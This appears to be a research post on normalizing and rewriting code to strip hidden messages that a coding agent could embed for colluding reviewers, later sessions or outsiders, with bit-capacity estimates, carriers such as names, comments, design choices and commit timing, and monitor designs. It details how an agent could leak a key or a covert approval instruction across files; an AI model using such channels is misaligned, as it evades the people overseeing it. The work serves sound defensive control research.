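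After GPT-4o rewrote the marked code, the decoder still recovered 76.9% of the bits in Java, 79.0% in JavaScript, 79.7% in Python and 83.5% in C++. Because guessing would recover 50%, these rates mean that at least 0.9 to 1.4 bits of information survived out of four. Recovery for SrcMarker and another scheme, CodeMark, fell to about 50%. SrcMarker partly survived rewriting in the RoCoMark experiment, though, which used different models and prompts and mostly different languages. Removal by one rewriter is therefore weak evidence that another would also remove the mark.

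The stored originals change how a supervisor should count. Suppose *P*₀ is the original program, *P* the marked one and *c*(*P*) the rewritten one. A reader who has *P*₀ can learn

*I*(*M*; *c*(*P*) | *P*₀),

the information about the message *M* that the rewritten file provides to someone who already knows the original. This can be larger than what the file reveals alone, because the reader no longer has to guess which features were there before. When an agent edits an existing file, the version history supplies such an original to anyone who can open the repository.

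A formatter would undo some of CLASP's changes, such as extra blank lines and different spacing around operators. Others, such as replacing `a / b` with `a * (1 / b)`, can alter a program's results. In Python, `49 / 49` gives 1.0, but `49 * (1 / 49)` gives 0.9999999999999999.

### Broken programs and the tests that catch them

In CLASP's experiment, at least 99% of the rewritten programs passed their tests, but these were short functions. Results on larger projects are worse. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) tested four models on refactoring code from ten open-source Java projects. The best, GPT-4o, had a test pass rate of 80.8%, and adding worked examples to the prompt helped little. Misunderstood or invented context caused 24.3% of the failures. Incorrect or inconsistent renaming caused another 15.3%, and renaming is one of the main things a supervisor would want from a rewriter.

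These figures come from older models. Peitek and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rarely broke a snippet, though each extra round carried some risk. The same model's reliability also varies between runs. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4o refactored a set of Python classes ten times, and about eight in ten classes passed all their tests in every run.

Tests miss some damage because a program can lose its calls to `assert` or `fail`, which stop a program or test when something is wrong, and still pass every test that supplies valid input. *REFINE* (2026) reports that these calls passed a preservation check in only 57.1% of outputs from each model it evaluated. The check compares the code without running it, so a failed check indicates a risk but doesn't prove that behaviour changed.

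Rule-based tools make mistakes too. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) covers 226 bugs collected over more than a decade from the refactoring tools of three widely used Java editors. But once a developer fixes a faulty rule, the fix applies to every later file, whereas a model can make a new mistake each time.

Cordeiro and colleagues use a tool to repair failures. It first restores missing imports and fixes simple syntax errors. It then gives a model the test output, an explanation of the error and a list of differences between the original and refactored files. It repeats this up to ten times. The pass rate rose from 68.4% to as much as 94.2%.

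They built the tool for ordinary refactoring and did not measure hidden information. If this kind of repair is used against a hidden channel, the list of differences shows the model the original choices again, and the model may restore them. If a file still fails and the supervisor accepts the original version, that file keeps its full capacity for hidden information.

### Choosing the rewriter

A supervisor should not give the rewriter the agent's conversation or private notes, which could reveal the message. A copy of the agent would be a poor rewriter even without that context, because it may share conventions stored in the model's weights. It could recognise a hidden choice and repeat it in different code.

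Using another developer's model doesn't solve the problem if both models have the written convention. In CLASP's experiments, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded each other's marks with at least 95% of the bits correct when nobody had altered the marked code. They needed only the shared list of changes and the original code.

A weaker rewriter can be either better or worse at removing hidden messages. For prose, Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker paraphraser because it was less likely to understand a hidden message and pass it on. For code, GPT-3.5-turbo was the weakest rewriter Choi and colleagues tested, and it removed by far the least because its rewriting was incomplete. None of these experiments used a rewriter that cooperated with the agent to preserve the message, so they don't show how much a capable one could pass on.

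A supervisor can make copying harder by running rule-based tools first. If a structural normalizer has already replaced `tokens` with `v_1` and deleted the comments, the rewriter has to invent new names and comments from what the program does, which comes closer to meeting the theorem's second premise. The new names then depend on the old ones only through whatever the normalizer left in place. However, this also increases the risk of errors. Peitek and colleagues cite a finding by Hu and colleagues that language models rely heavily on meaningful names and understand code poorly without them.

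## What can no canonicalizer remove?

Each kind of tool gives different outputs for some equivalent versions of a program. An ideal tool's output would depend only on the program's behaviour, but nobody can build such a tool for an ordinary programming language. Even an ideal tool would keep any information that an agent put into the behaviour itself.

### Why a perfect tool is impossible

*Rice's Theorem* (East Carolina University) defines two programs as equivalent if they give the same answer to every input, with running forever counted as an answer. A perfect canonicalizer *c* would satisfy *c*(*p*) = *c*(*q*) exactly when *p* and *q* are equivalent. Anyone with such a tool could test whether two programs are equivalent by running it on both and comparing the results.

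That test would also solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. In the second function below, `run` executes some other program and discards its output:

```python
def f(n):
    return n * n

def g(n):
    run(other_program)
    return n * n
```

If the other program finishes, `g` squares its input just as `f` does, but if it runs forever, `g` never returns. A perfect canonicalizer would therefore give `f` and `g` the same output exactly when the other program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so no algorithm can be a perfect canonicalizer. *Rice's theorem*, from 1951, shows more generally that no algorithm can always answer a given yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour from its code, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

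The proof concerns tools that must handle every possible program. It shows that any such tool that preserves behaviour will give different outputs for some pair of equivalent programs. A developer can add a rule for that pair, but others will always remain. A tool can still merge the two versions of `mean_length`, and the proof doesn't establish how many bits must survive in ordinary code.

### Simpler languages have standard forms

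Perfect normalization is possible in less expressive languages. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so if it always finishes, a table of its outputs is a perfect standard form. Search patterns built only from sequence, choice and repetition also have one, because each corresponds to a machine with a finite number of states, and all equivalent patterns lead to the same smallest machine. For example, the pattern `\w+` in `mean_length` matches the same words as `\w\w*`, so both lead to the same smallest machine.

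*Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Smolka, Foster and colleagues, 2019) covers programs made of sequences, `if` statements and `while` loops, and treats the individual tests and actions as black boxes. Its method checks program equivalence in nearly linear time. It can show that negating a test and swapping the two branches changes nothing, but not that `total += x` and `total = total + x` agree for integers, because that depends on what the actions do.

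### Searching many equivalent forms at once

For ordinary code, a tool must use rewriting rules, and the order it applies them in can affect the result. Suppose one rule turns `n * 2` into `n << 1`, which doubles an integer by shifting its binary digits, and another simplifies `(n * 2) // 2` to `n`. If the first rule runs first, the expression becomes `(n << 1) // 2`, and the second rule no longer matches.

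*Equality saturation* avoids this problem by keeping every version. It keeps the original expression and adds the result of each rule to it (*rEGGression*, 2025). It stores the versions in an *e-graph*, a set of classes that each hold equivalent expressions, whose parts are again classes (*Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, 2026). Different versions can therefore share common parts. E-graphs date from the late 1970s, and Willsey, Nandi and colleagues made them much faster for equality saturation in *egg* (2020).

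A sum of eight integer variables can be written in 17,297,280 ways, counting every order and every placement of brackets, which is enough to hide 24 bits. An e-graph can hold all of them in only 255 classes, one for each non-empty subset of the variables.

Once applying the rules adds nothing new, the tool can pick the best version according to a cost model, as *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025) describes. If every rule works in both directions and the tool breaks ties in a fixed way, it produces the same output for all versions that the rules connect, so the 24 bits in the example disappear. *HEC* (2025) uses the same structure to check changes to code, since two programs in the same class must be equivalent.

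However, the process often can't finish because some rules make the graph grow without end. The tool then has to stop at a time limit, so it may still produce different outputs for equivalent programs.

### Decisions that the task leaves open

A perfect canonicalizer would leave the writer only the choice of behaviour, such as whether `mean_length` returns 0 or `None` for a text without words. How much hidden information that choice can carry depends on what counts as behaviour. If a supervisor also wants to preserve speed or memory use, fewer programs are equivalent and more information can survive.

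Suppose an agent has to write a program that reads a file of orders and prints each customer's total. The task description leaves ten decisions open, each with four acceptable options:

| Decision | Four options |
|---|---|
| Order without an amount | Skip it, count it as 0, list it separately, stop |
| Empty file | Print nothing, a heading, a message, an error |
| Default output format | Plain text, CSV, JSON, Markdown |
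| Order of customers | By name, by total, by number of orders, as in the file |
| Error message for a missing file | Four wordings |
| Test data | Four sets of sample orders |
| Library for reading the file | `csv`, pandas, Polars, DuckDB |
| Library for command-line options | `argparse`, Click, Typer, docopt |
| Algorithm | Running totals, sorting first, one pass per customer, a database query |
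| Division into files | One, two, three or four files |

If the ten choices are independent and each has four equally likely options, the agent can produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, which hold 20 bits. Formatting removes none of those bits. A perfect canonicalizer would remove the eight bits in the last four choices, which need not affect the program's output, and keep the other twelve. Existing tools generally leave all ten choices unchanged. *Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that meaning-preserving rewriting leaves choices of strategy and algorithm in place.

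Four options is a low estimate for some of these decisions. For example, eight functions can be divided among files in 4,140 ways, enough to encode 12 bits, although most of those divisions would look odd.

A tighter specification reduces the capacity before any code exists. If the task description settles the first four decisions, 12 bits remain. A list of approved libraries reduces this to 8 bits if it has one for each purpose, or 10 if it has two for each purpose. If the supervisor uses the one-library list and also supplies the test data and error messages, 4 bits remain, in the choice of algorithm and the division into files. But someone has to write the specification, and one that settled everything would be close to the program itself.

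### How much do models' choices vary?

The count of 20 bits assumes an agent uses all four options equally often, but measurements suggest agents usually favour one strongly. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four coding agents to add a feature to a small web application. They studied six open details one at a time, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or a string, and their tests accepted both forms. When the repository had no examples to copy, the agents took the same default in 359 of 360 runs. At that rate, each choice has an entropy of about 0.03 bits instead of 1.

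d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used five kinds of task with many correct answers. In one, a Python function could return any of several hundred valid results. On the hardest of the three levels tested, these problems had about 355 valid results on average, but 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of only 1.34 different ones.

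They also compared how much seven frontier models varied the form of their correct answers across the five kinds of task. The effective number of forms is 1/Σ*q*², where *q* is the share of correct answers that take a particular form. It equals 1 when all correct answers are the same. The measured values ranged from 1.17 to 1.47, which puts a lower bound of 0.2 to 0.6 bits per task on the entropy. d'Aliberti and colleagues trace the lack of variety to reinforcement learning, which rewards all correct answers equally. A form that the model already favours appears more often, so training reinforces it more often.

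Vague instructions don't always produce varied behaviour either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models solve ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 short Python tasks 25 times each. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, 23.8% to 61.6% of the tasks produced only one behaviour. One task they describe asks for the maximum of a list containing numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number, although the benchmark's tests expected the largest integer.

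Twenty-five identical results don't prove that the entropy is zero. They show only, with 95% confidence, that other behaviours occur less than about 11% of the time, and a single alternative at that rate would still mean 0.5 bits of entropy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) reports that the estimated entropy of GPT-4o's behaviour on 175 contest problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty. These problems were hard, so some of that variety came from wrong programs, which tests could reject.

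Algorithms vary more. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between solutions to calculate an effective number of different algorithms. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, and people's solutions scored 14.27. The score is the exponential of an entropy, so these figures correspond to 2.3 and 3.8 bits. The figures are rough because the similarity measure agreed only moderately with the judgments of stronger models.

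Models' library choices range from nearly fixed to fairly open. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight older models to start several kinds of project, 100 times each. All eight used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of the database projects. For deep learning, Claude 3.5 Haiku used TensorFlow in 75% of its responses and PyTorch in 25%, which gives the choice 0.8 bits of entropy. Larger designs can be uniform too. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents that had to design a library arrived at the same design in eleven of fifteen tasks.

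If the ten decisions in the example varied as little as Zhu and colleagues' six details, they would hold about 0.3 bits in total. At the 0.2 to 0.6 bits per decision that d'Aliberti and colleagues found, they would hold 2 to 6 bits. Only the contest algorithms reached the 2 bits per decision assumed in the 20-bit count. That count is right for a supervisor who checks only whether each choice is acceptable. A supervisor who knows the agent's habits and looks for departures from them across many files could limit the channel to much less.

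A model can depart from its habits, though. Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked Gemma 4 31B for a solution different from its earlier ones, and the results had 70.5% as much variety as the same number of human solutions. An agent could use such variety to hide a message, but it would risk standing out.

### Choices depend on context

To spot unusual choices, a supervisor has to know what the agent would normally do in the same context. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models 11 tasks, each solvable by several types of algorithm, and added a line or two of context. In five commercial models, changing this context typically shifted an algorithm's share of solutions by up to 40 percentage points. Across all models, 89% of tree-traversal solutions used recursion when the prompt stressed readability, and none did when it stressed memory. Even team names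 and project codenames shifted the shares by 26 points on average.

An unusual algorithm may therefore reflect a project's name rather than a hidden message. It may also unintentionally reveal something about the prompt to an outsider who sees only the code.

Existing code has a similar effect. When all the existing code in Zhu and colleagues' repository used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. Mixed examples made some choices less predictable. When one of three related files handled errors in the less usual way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied that file in 8 of 15 runs, which is almost a full bit of ordinary variation. Making a repository's conventions consistent would remove much of this variation, which a hidden channel could use as cover.

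Written rules work better than examples. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models wrote a working program in the required form in 59 of 60 runs when given a rule that contradicted the existing code, compared with 38 of 60 when given only a code example. Narula and colleagues found that models used the algorithm named in the prompt in 118 of 120 runs. A rule also lets a supervisor check automatically for exceptions.

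### Carriers outside the code file

Normalizing source files doesn't change the commit messages, file names, and branch names an agent chooses when it submits work to a shared repository, how it divides that work into commits, or when it makes them.

These carriers can hold as much as the design decisions. Ten independent commits can appear in 10! orders, so the choice of order can hold 21.8 bits. If an agent could plausibly make a commit at any second within an hour, the time of that one commit could hold another 11.8 bits. Choosing among four plausible names for each of five new files would add 10 bits.

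Most of these are easier to remove than a choice of algorithm. A supervisor can specify file names in advance, combine all the commits into one, set its recorded time and write its message from a template. The original commits must then stay out of the shared repository, because anyone who can open them can read the information hidden in them. A reader who watches the repository can also see when new work arrives, so closing the timing channel would require releasing changes on a fixed schedule.

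## Should normalization be part of overseeing coding agents?

Normalization protects only those who read the code after the tool has run, so a supervisor has to decide where each tool belongs in the workflow. Formatters and import sorters can run on nearly everything an agent submits, because they have few drawbacks and keep the code readable. Tools that delete comments or replace names remove far more hidden information, but they make code harder to understand, so they are better suited to copies of the code.

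### Four places to run a tool

| Where the tool runs | Who no longer sees what it removes | Who still does |
|---|---|---|
| On a copy for a reviewing model | The reviewing model | Anyone who opens the stored file, including the same agent later |
| On every file an agent opens | Other agents, and the same agent in a later session | Human readers, outsiders and models trained on the stored files |
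| Before merging, when the code joins the shared version of the project | Everyone who sees only the merged version | Reviewers of the original proposal, and anyone who can open it later |
| Before training | Future models trained on the code | Everyone who reads the repository |

Many teams run their formatter as an automatic check on a pull request. By then the agent's original code is already on the hosting service, where reviewers, other agents and sometimes the public can read it. A supervisor can keep the original out of the repository by running the tool between the agent's workspace and the repository. This covers all the readers in the table, but only for the carriers that the tool removes. The tool's output also has to work and remain readable, which rules out most structural normalizers at this stage.

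Tools used on training data should be gentle too, because models imitate the form of the code they learn from. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, fine-tuned two models on only 50 Java samples with the layout removed. Both then wrote more compact code, with output 35.9% shorter for Gemini 1.5 and 24.8% shorter for GPT-4o. A model trained on files full of names like `v_0` would probably learn to write such names too.

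### How many bits matter?

An agent might want to hide a 128-bit encryption key, a short instruction, or a yes or no. The instruction "approve this change without comment" has 35 characters, or about 21 bits at Roger and Greenblatt's rate of 600 bits per kilobyte of prose. The table gives rough estimates of how many 100-line Python files each message would need.

| Tools applied | Bits left per file | Files for the key | Files for the instruction | Files for a yes or no |
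|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter and import sorter | About 230 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Structural normalizer as well | About 24 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rules for eight pairs of equivalent constructions as well | About 4 | 32 | 6 | 1 |

The 230 bits consist of 108 for three comments, 88 for the words in variable names, 11 for the style of those names and 24 for Choi and colleagues' eight pairs. The 4-bit estimate is for ten open design decisions made by an agent that keeps to its habits. An agent that chose freely among acceptable options could fit about 20 bits into the same decisions. A real file may hold less than the table shows, because comments and names have to suit the code, or more, because the estimates leave out strings, public names and the order of functions.

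Small residuals add up across files. An agent that writes 20 such files a day could send 80 bits a day at 4 bits per file, enough to send the key in two days. At 0.3 bits per file, sending the key would take about three weeks. The agent can also send more bits by rewriting an old file, because each new version gives it a new set of choices.

Repetition also makes a very weak signal reliable. Suppose a reader can guess a hidden yes-or-no answer from one file with 60% accuracy. That file carries only 0.03 bits, and nobody would notice the pattern. But if the agent repeats the same answer in 101 files and the guesses are independent, the majority guess is right about 98% of the time.

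Limiting bits is therefore most useful against large secrets. For a key, keeping it out of the agent's reach is an even better defence. No limit can prevent a one-bit signal, because the agent can always send one by submitting its work or holding it back. The effect of that signal depends on whether a reader acts on it. A supervisor can make that less likely by choosing a reviewer that isn't a copy of the agent, and by not letting a single model's approval decide a merge.

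### What makes normalization attractive

Rule-based normalization takes little time. Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes layout before a model reads code and restores a standard layout afterwards, and it takes 76 milliseconds per sample on average. Removing layout also shortened the code that models read by 24.5%, so a team that pays by the token could save money.

Given the same code, version and settings, a formatter produces the same output every time, so anyone can repeat the step and check it. It also works without anyone having to recognise a hidden message.

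A supervisor can also compare the original file with the normalized one to see what the tool changed. If an agent usually submits formatted code, the comparison should show almost no changes, so forty irregular spaces in one file would be worth investigating, even though the tool has already removed them. The supervisor learns much less from a comparison that shows no changes, because a message could still be hidden in carriers the tool doesn't change.

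### Start with the steps that lose nothing

Metere's monitor, described in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, offers a model for introducing such tools gradually, although he designed it for outgoing messages rather than source files. Every message passes through a single checkpoint, which runs a series of stages in a fixed order. Detectors come straight after the canonicalizer, before any stage that changes the wording, so that they measure what the agent tried to send. Stages that control timing and volume come last.

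At first, the monitor enforces only the block on secrets and the steps that readers won't notice. The other stages start in audit mode, which keeps a log but lets every message through. An operator can then see how much ordinary traffic each stage would have damaged, and switch the stages on for one destination at a time.

The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and each suspicious message uses up some of it. For example, the monitor subtracts up to 6 bits for every character of base64, a common way to write arbitrary data as text. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere deliberately overestimates the number of hidden bits, so a harmless attachment can also use up the budget.

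The monitor blocks the message if an enforcing stage crashes, but if the optional rewriting model is unavailable, it sends the text on without rewriting it. A supervisor who relies on rewriting to close a hidden channel would want to block the message in that case too.

A supervisor could enforce a formatter and a check for invisible characters immediately. Tools that remove comments, rename identifiers or rewrite equivalent constructions into one form could start in audit mode, logging how many changes they would make and whether the program would still pass its tests. Import sorting might also need a short audit, since some programs depend on the order of their imports.

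A bit budget for code would have to be small to protect a key. An attacker who has learned 88 of a key's 128 bits can feasibly find the other 40 by trying about a trillion combinations. To keep at least 80 bits unknown, the agent must leak no more than 48 during the key's lifetime. If the team replaces its keys every 30 days, the budget is 1.6 bits a day. One file with 24 residual bits would use up 15 days' budget, so a strict budget would stop ordinary work in a busy repository. It is more practical for destinations that receive little code, such as a monthly public release.

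### What human reviewers lose

Deleting comments and replacing names also takes information away from honest readers. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science students short Python and JavaScript functions and asked them to predict the output for a given input. Each student saw only one of the five versions of any function.

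| Version of the code | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.5% |
| Uninformative names | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% |
| Rearranged control flow | 34.2% |
| Uninformative names and rearranged control flow | 31.1% |

Accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points lower with uninformative names, a difference that could easily be chance with roughly 120 answers per version. The effect on time was clearer. Students took about 140 seconds per question with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions.

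The experiment probably understates what a reviewer would lose. Even in the original version, Nguyen and colleagues had replaced the function names with a neutral placeholder, and a function's name is often the best clue to its purpose. Predicting a function's output also requires less understanding of its purpose than reviewing it does. A reviewer has to judge whether the code does what the team wanted, which a comment or a good name often makes clear.

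### What reviewing models lose

Models need layout much less than people do. Pan and colleagues asked ten models to fill in missing parts of programs, with and without the usual spacing, indentation and line breaks. Average accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% of the tasks with the layout and 80.0% without it. Removing only one kind of layout was riskier, and made Gemini 1.5 do noticeably worse.

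Removing the layout from a copy of the code can even eliminate carriers that a formatter leaves in place, such as optional blank lines. Pan and colleagues' tool deletes blank lines and joins statements together in Java, C++ and C#. In Python, it can remove only extra spaces, because the language needs indentation and line breaks.

Names matter more. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had models summarize Python classes before and after renaming. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code but only described the renamed version line by line. The loss was much smaller for contest programs, whose variables often have one-letter names anyway. Renaming also made models less accurate at predicting a program's output, even though names don't affect it.

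Misleading names harm models' understanding of code more than neutral ones do. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o mini was right 88% of the time with the original names, 80% with placeholders such as `var0`, and 68% with names borrowed from an unrelated program. When the model had to choose between the correct description and one that fitted the borrowed names, it chose correctly 99% of the time with original names or placeholders, but 76% with borrowed names.

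Misleading names can hurt small models more than people. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave several models the same questions as the 50 students. The most accurate model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students lost 2.4 points when the names were misleading. Replacing an agent's names with neutral ones could therefore help a reviewing model if the originals were misleading, as well as removing any message hidden in them.

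Stronger models cope better with altered code, at least in short functions. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate functions from four languages into Python after altering the functions in five ways, including renaming, adding code that never runs, and stripping comments and white space. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell by 12.2 points. Before relying on a reviewing model, a supervisor should test it on normalized code, ideally code with known bugs, because translating a function doesn't show whether a model can find a flaw in it.

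### Can someone put the names back?

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, having a model restore readable names before the review made the results worse for six of the seven models. GPT-4.1 scored 90.0% on the altered code and 86.8% on code it had first restored. Restoration sometimes changed the program as well as the names. In one Java function, a model changed the end of a loop from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, so the restored version skipped the last element, and a reviewer would see a bug that wasn't in the agent's code.

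Restoration can also preserve what the supervisor wanted to remove. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that wrong but plausible names persisted in the code the model reconstructed. This is another reason to remove the agent's names before asking a model for new ones.

A safer method would have a model suggest names and comments, based on the normalized copy and the supervisor's task description, and a rule-based tool insert them. The model would never edit the program's logic, so it couldn't introduce the bugs that rewriting a whole file can cause. In the estimate for a 100-line file, this would replace the carriers that hold about 207 of the 230 bits that survive formatting. The code would still be readable enough to merge.

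The new words could be wrong, though. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong name can be worse than a placeholder, and GPT-4o's failure to recognise Minesweeper shows that a model can miss a program's purpose when it has only the code. The task description should help. No study seems to have tested this arrangement, so a team would have to try it on its own code first.

### Keeping the original and normalizing a copy

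Keeping the original code avoids most of the drawbacks. A human reviewer can read the agent's names and comments while a reviewing model gets a normalized copy. If the tool stores a table that links each placeholder to the original name, a person reading the copy can look up `v_1`. An error in the copy also can't break the product, because the team ships the original.

However, this protects only against collusion with the reviewing model. If later sessions or outsiders are the concern, the supervisor has to merge a normalized version and move the original to an archive that only a few people can open. Investigators could still use the archive to study the agent's style or look for a hidden message.

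With both versions, the reviewing model can also judge the original and the copy separately, which is a form of Denamganaï's test. A verdict that changes after formatting is suspicious, because layout rarely affects how well a model understands code. Renaming can make code harder for the model to understand, so a change after renaming may be innocent. If a different model's verdict changes in the same way, poorer understanding is the more likely cause.

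### A clean file can still mislead

A reviewer who knows that a file has passed through a normalizer may check it less carefully. That would be a mistake, because a tool that preserves behaviour also preserves every bug and deliberate flaw. Hidden information may also remain in whatever the tool leaves unchanged.

Careful wording in the tool's report can reduce this risk. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, address a similar problem: people may take a watermark detector's results as proof. They propose three results, "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive", and a certificate stating the conditions under which the detector's error rates hold. A normalizer's report could likewise list the carriers it standardized, the ones it left alone and an estimate of the remaining bits. For example, "Layout and import order standardized; names, comments and strings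 unchanged" is harder to misread than "clean".

### Watermarks in generated code

Normalization also removes marks that someone may want to keep. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 support machine-readable marking from the start. The United Nations University reports that the marking applies worldwide and covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

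Anthropic bases its text watermark on SynthID-Text, a method from Google. Whenever several next tokens are acceptable, a secret key slightly favours some of them, and a detector with the same key checks whether the favoured tokens appear more often than chance would predict. In the simplest version of the method, which Delbianco and colleagues analyse, each token scores 0 or 1. Ordinary text scores 1 half the time. In marked text, the probability of a 1 rises by

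(1 − *C*)/4,

where *C* is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, *C* is 0.5 and the probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. If one token has a probability of 95% and another 5%, it rises to only 52.4%. When the next token is certain, there is no signal at all.

Many tokens in code are nearly certain because the language's grammar and the program's logic determine them. Android Authority reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that generated code leaves less room for the watermark. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection in code was close to chance. The watermark lowered the share of correct programs by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

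Editing weakens the signal further. Each token's score also depends on a few tokens before it, usually four, so a change to any of the five erases the signal from that score. If an editor replaces a random share *δ* of the tokens, the share of scores that keep their signal is

(1 − *δ*)⁵.

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 30% leaves 17%. The amount of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the share left intact, so it rises about threefold in the first case and 35-fold in the second. A minifier doesn't choose tokens at random, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of its effect. But renaming every local variable would destroy most of a signal that was already barely detectable.

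Normalizing code therefore removes little of this kind of evidence. It removes more when a team uses a watermark designed for code, such as Choi and colleagues' scheme. A team that needs to prove where its code came from can instead keep a signed record of which agent submitted which file and when. The supervisor should create the record in a fixed format so the agent can't hide anything in it.

A watermark can itself be a hidden channel. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider that used a different key for each customer could identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information, but no outside test can confirm how the company assigns its keys. Removing the mark would benefit a team that worries about this.

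### Does the EU AI Act require marks in code?

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The European Commission's guidelines (2026) exclude source code from the duty. The Commission argues that the article is meant to protect people from deception, and that source code is meant for computers to run. The exclusion covers scripts, queries and configuration files, and may also cover comments that are integral to the code. The duty also doesn't apply to messages that agents exchange without any person seeing them, or to a model's intermediate reasoning steps.

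The guidelines explain the law but don't change it. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), now describes them as adopted.

Formatting code, renaming its variables or deleting its comments should not put a provider in breach of Article 50(2), since the provider had no duty to mark the code. The rule is less clear for text around the code. The law firm William Fry expects the exclusion to cover comments and docstrings but not separate documentation or explanations for users. A long pull request description might also count as ordinary text, because people read it.

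Short messages raise fewer problems in practice. Many providers, including Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice on complying with the article. Delbianco and colleagues report that this code of practice requires watermarks only in free text of more than 200 tokens, so a one-line commit message falls below the limit.

Article 50(2) places its duty on the provider of the AI system. A team that normalizes an agent's documentation afterwards is usually not the provider, though it may still have reasons to preserve the mark, such as its contract with the provider. If the provider builds normalization into its own agent, it would have to mark the final version, because rewriting a manual would weaken a watermark already in the text. For example, the rewriting model could apply the watermark as it writes.
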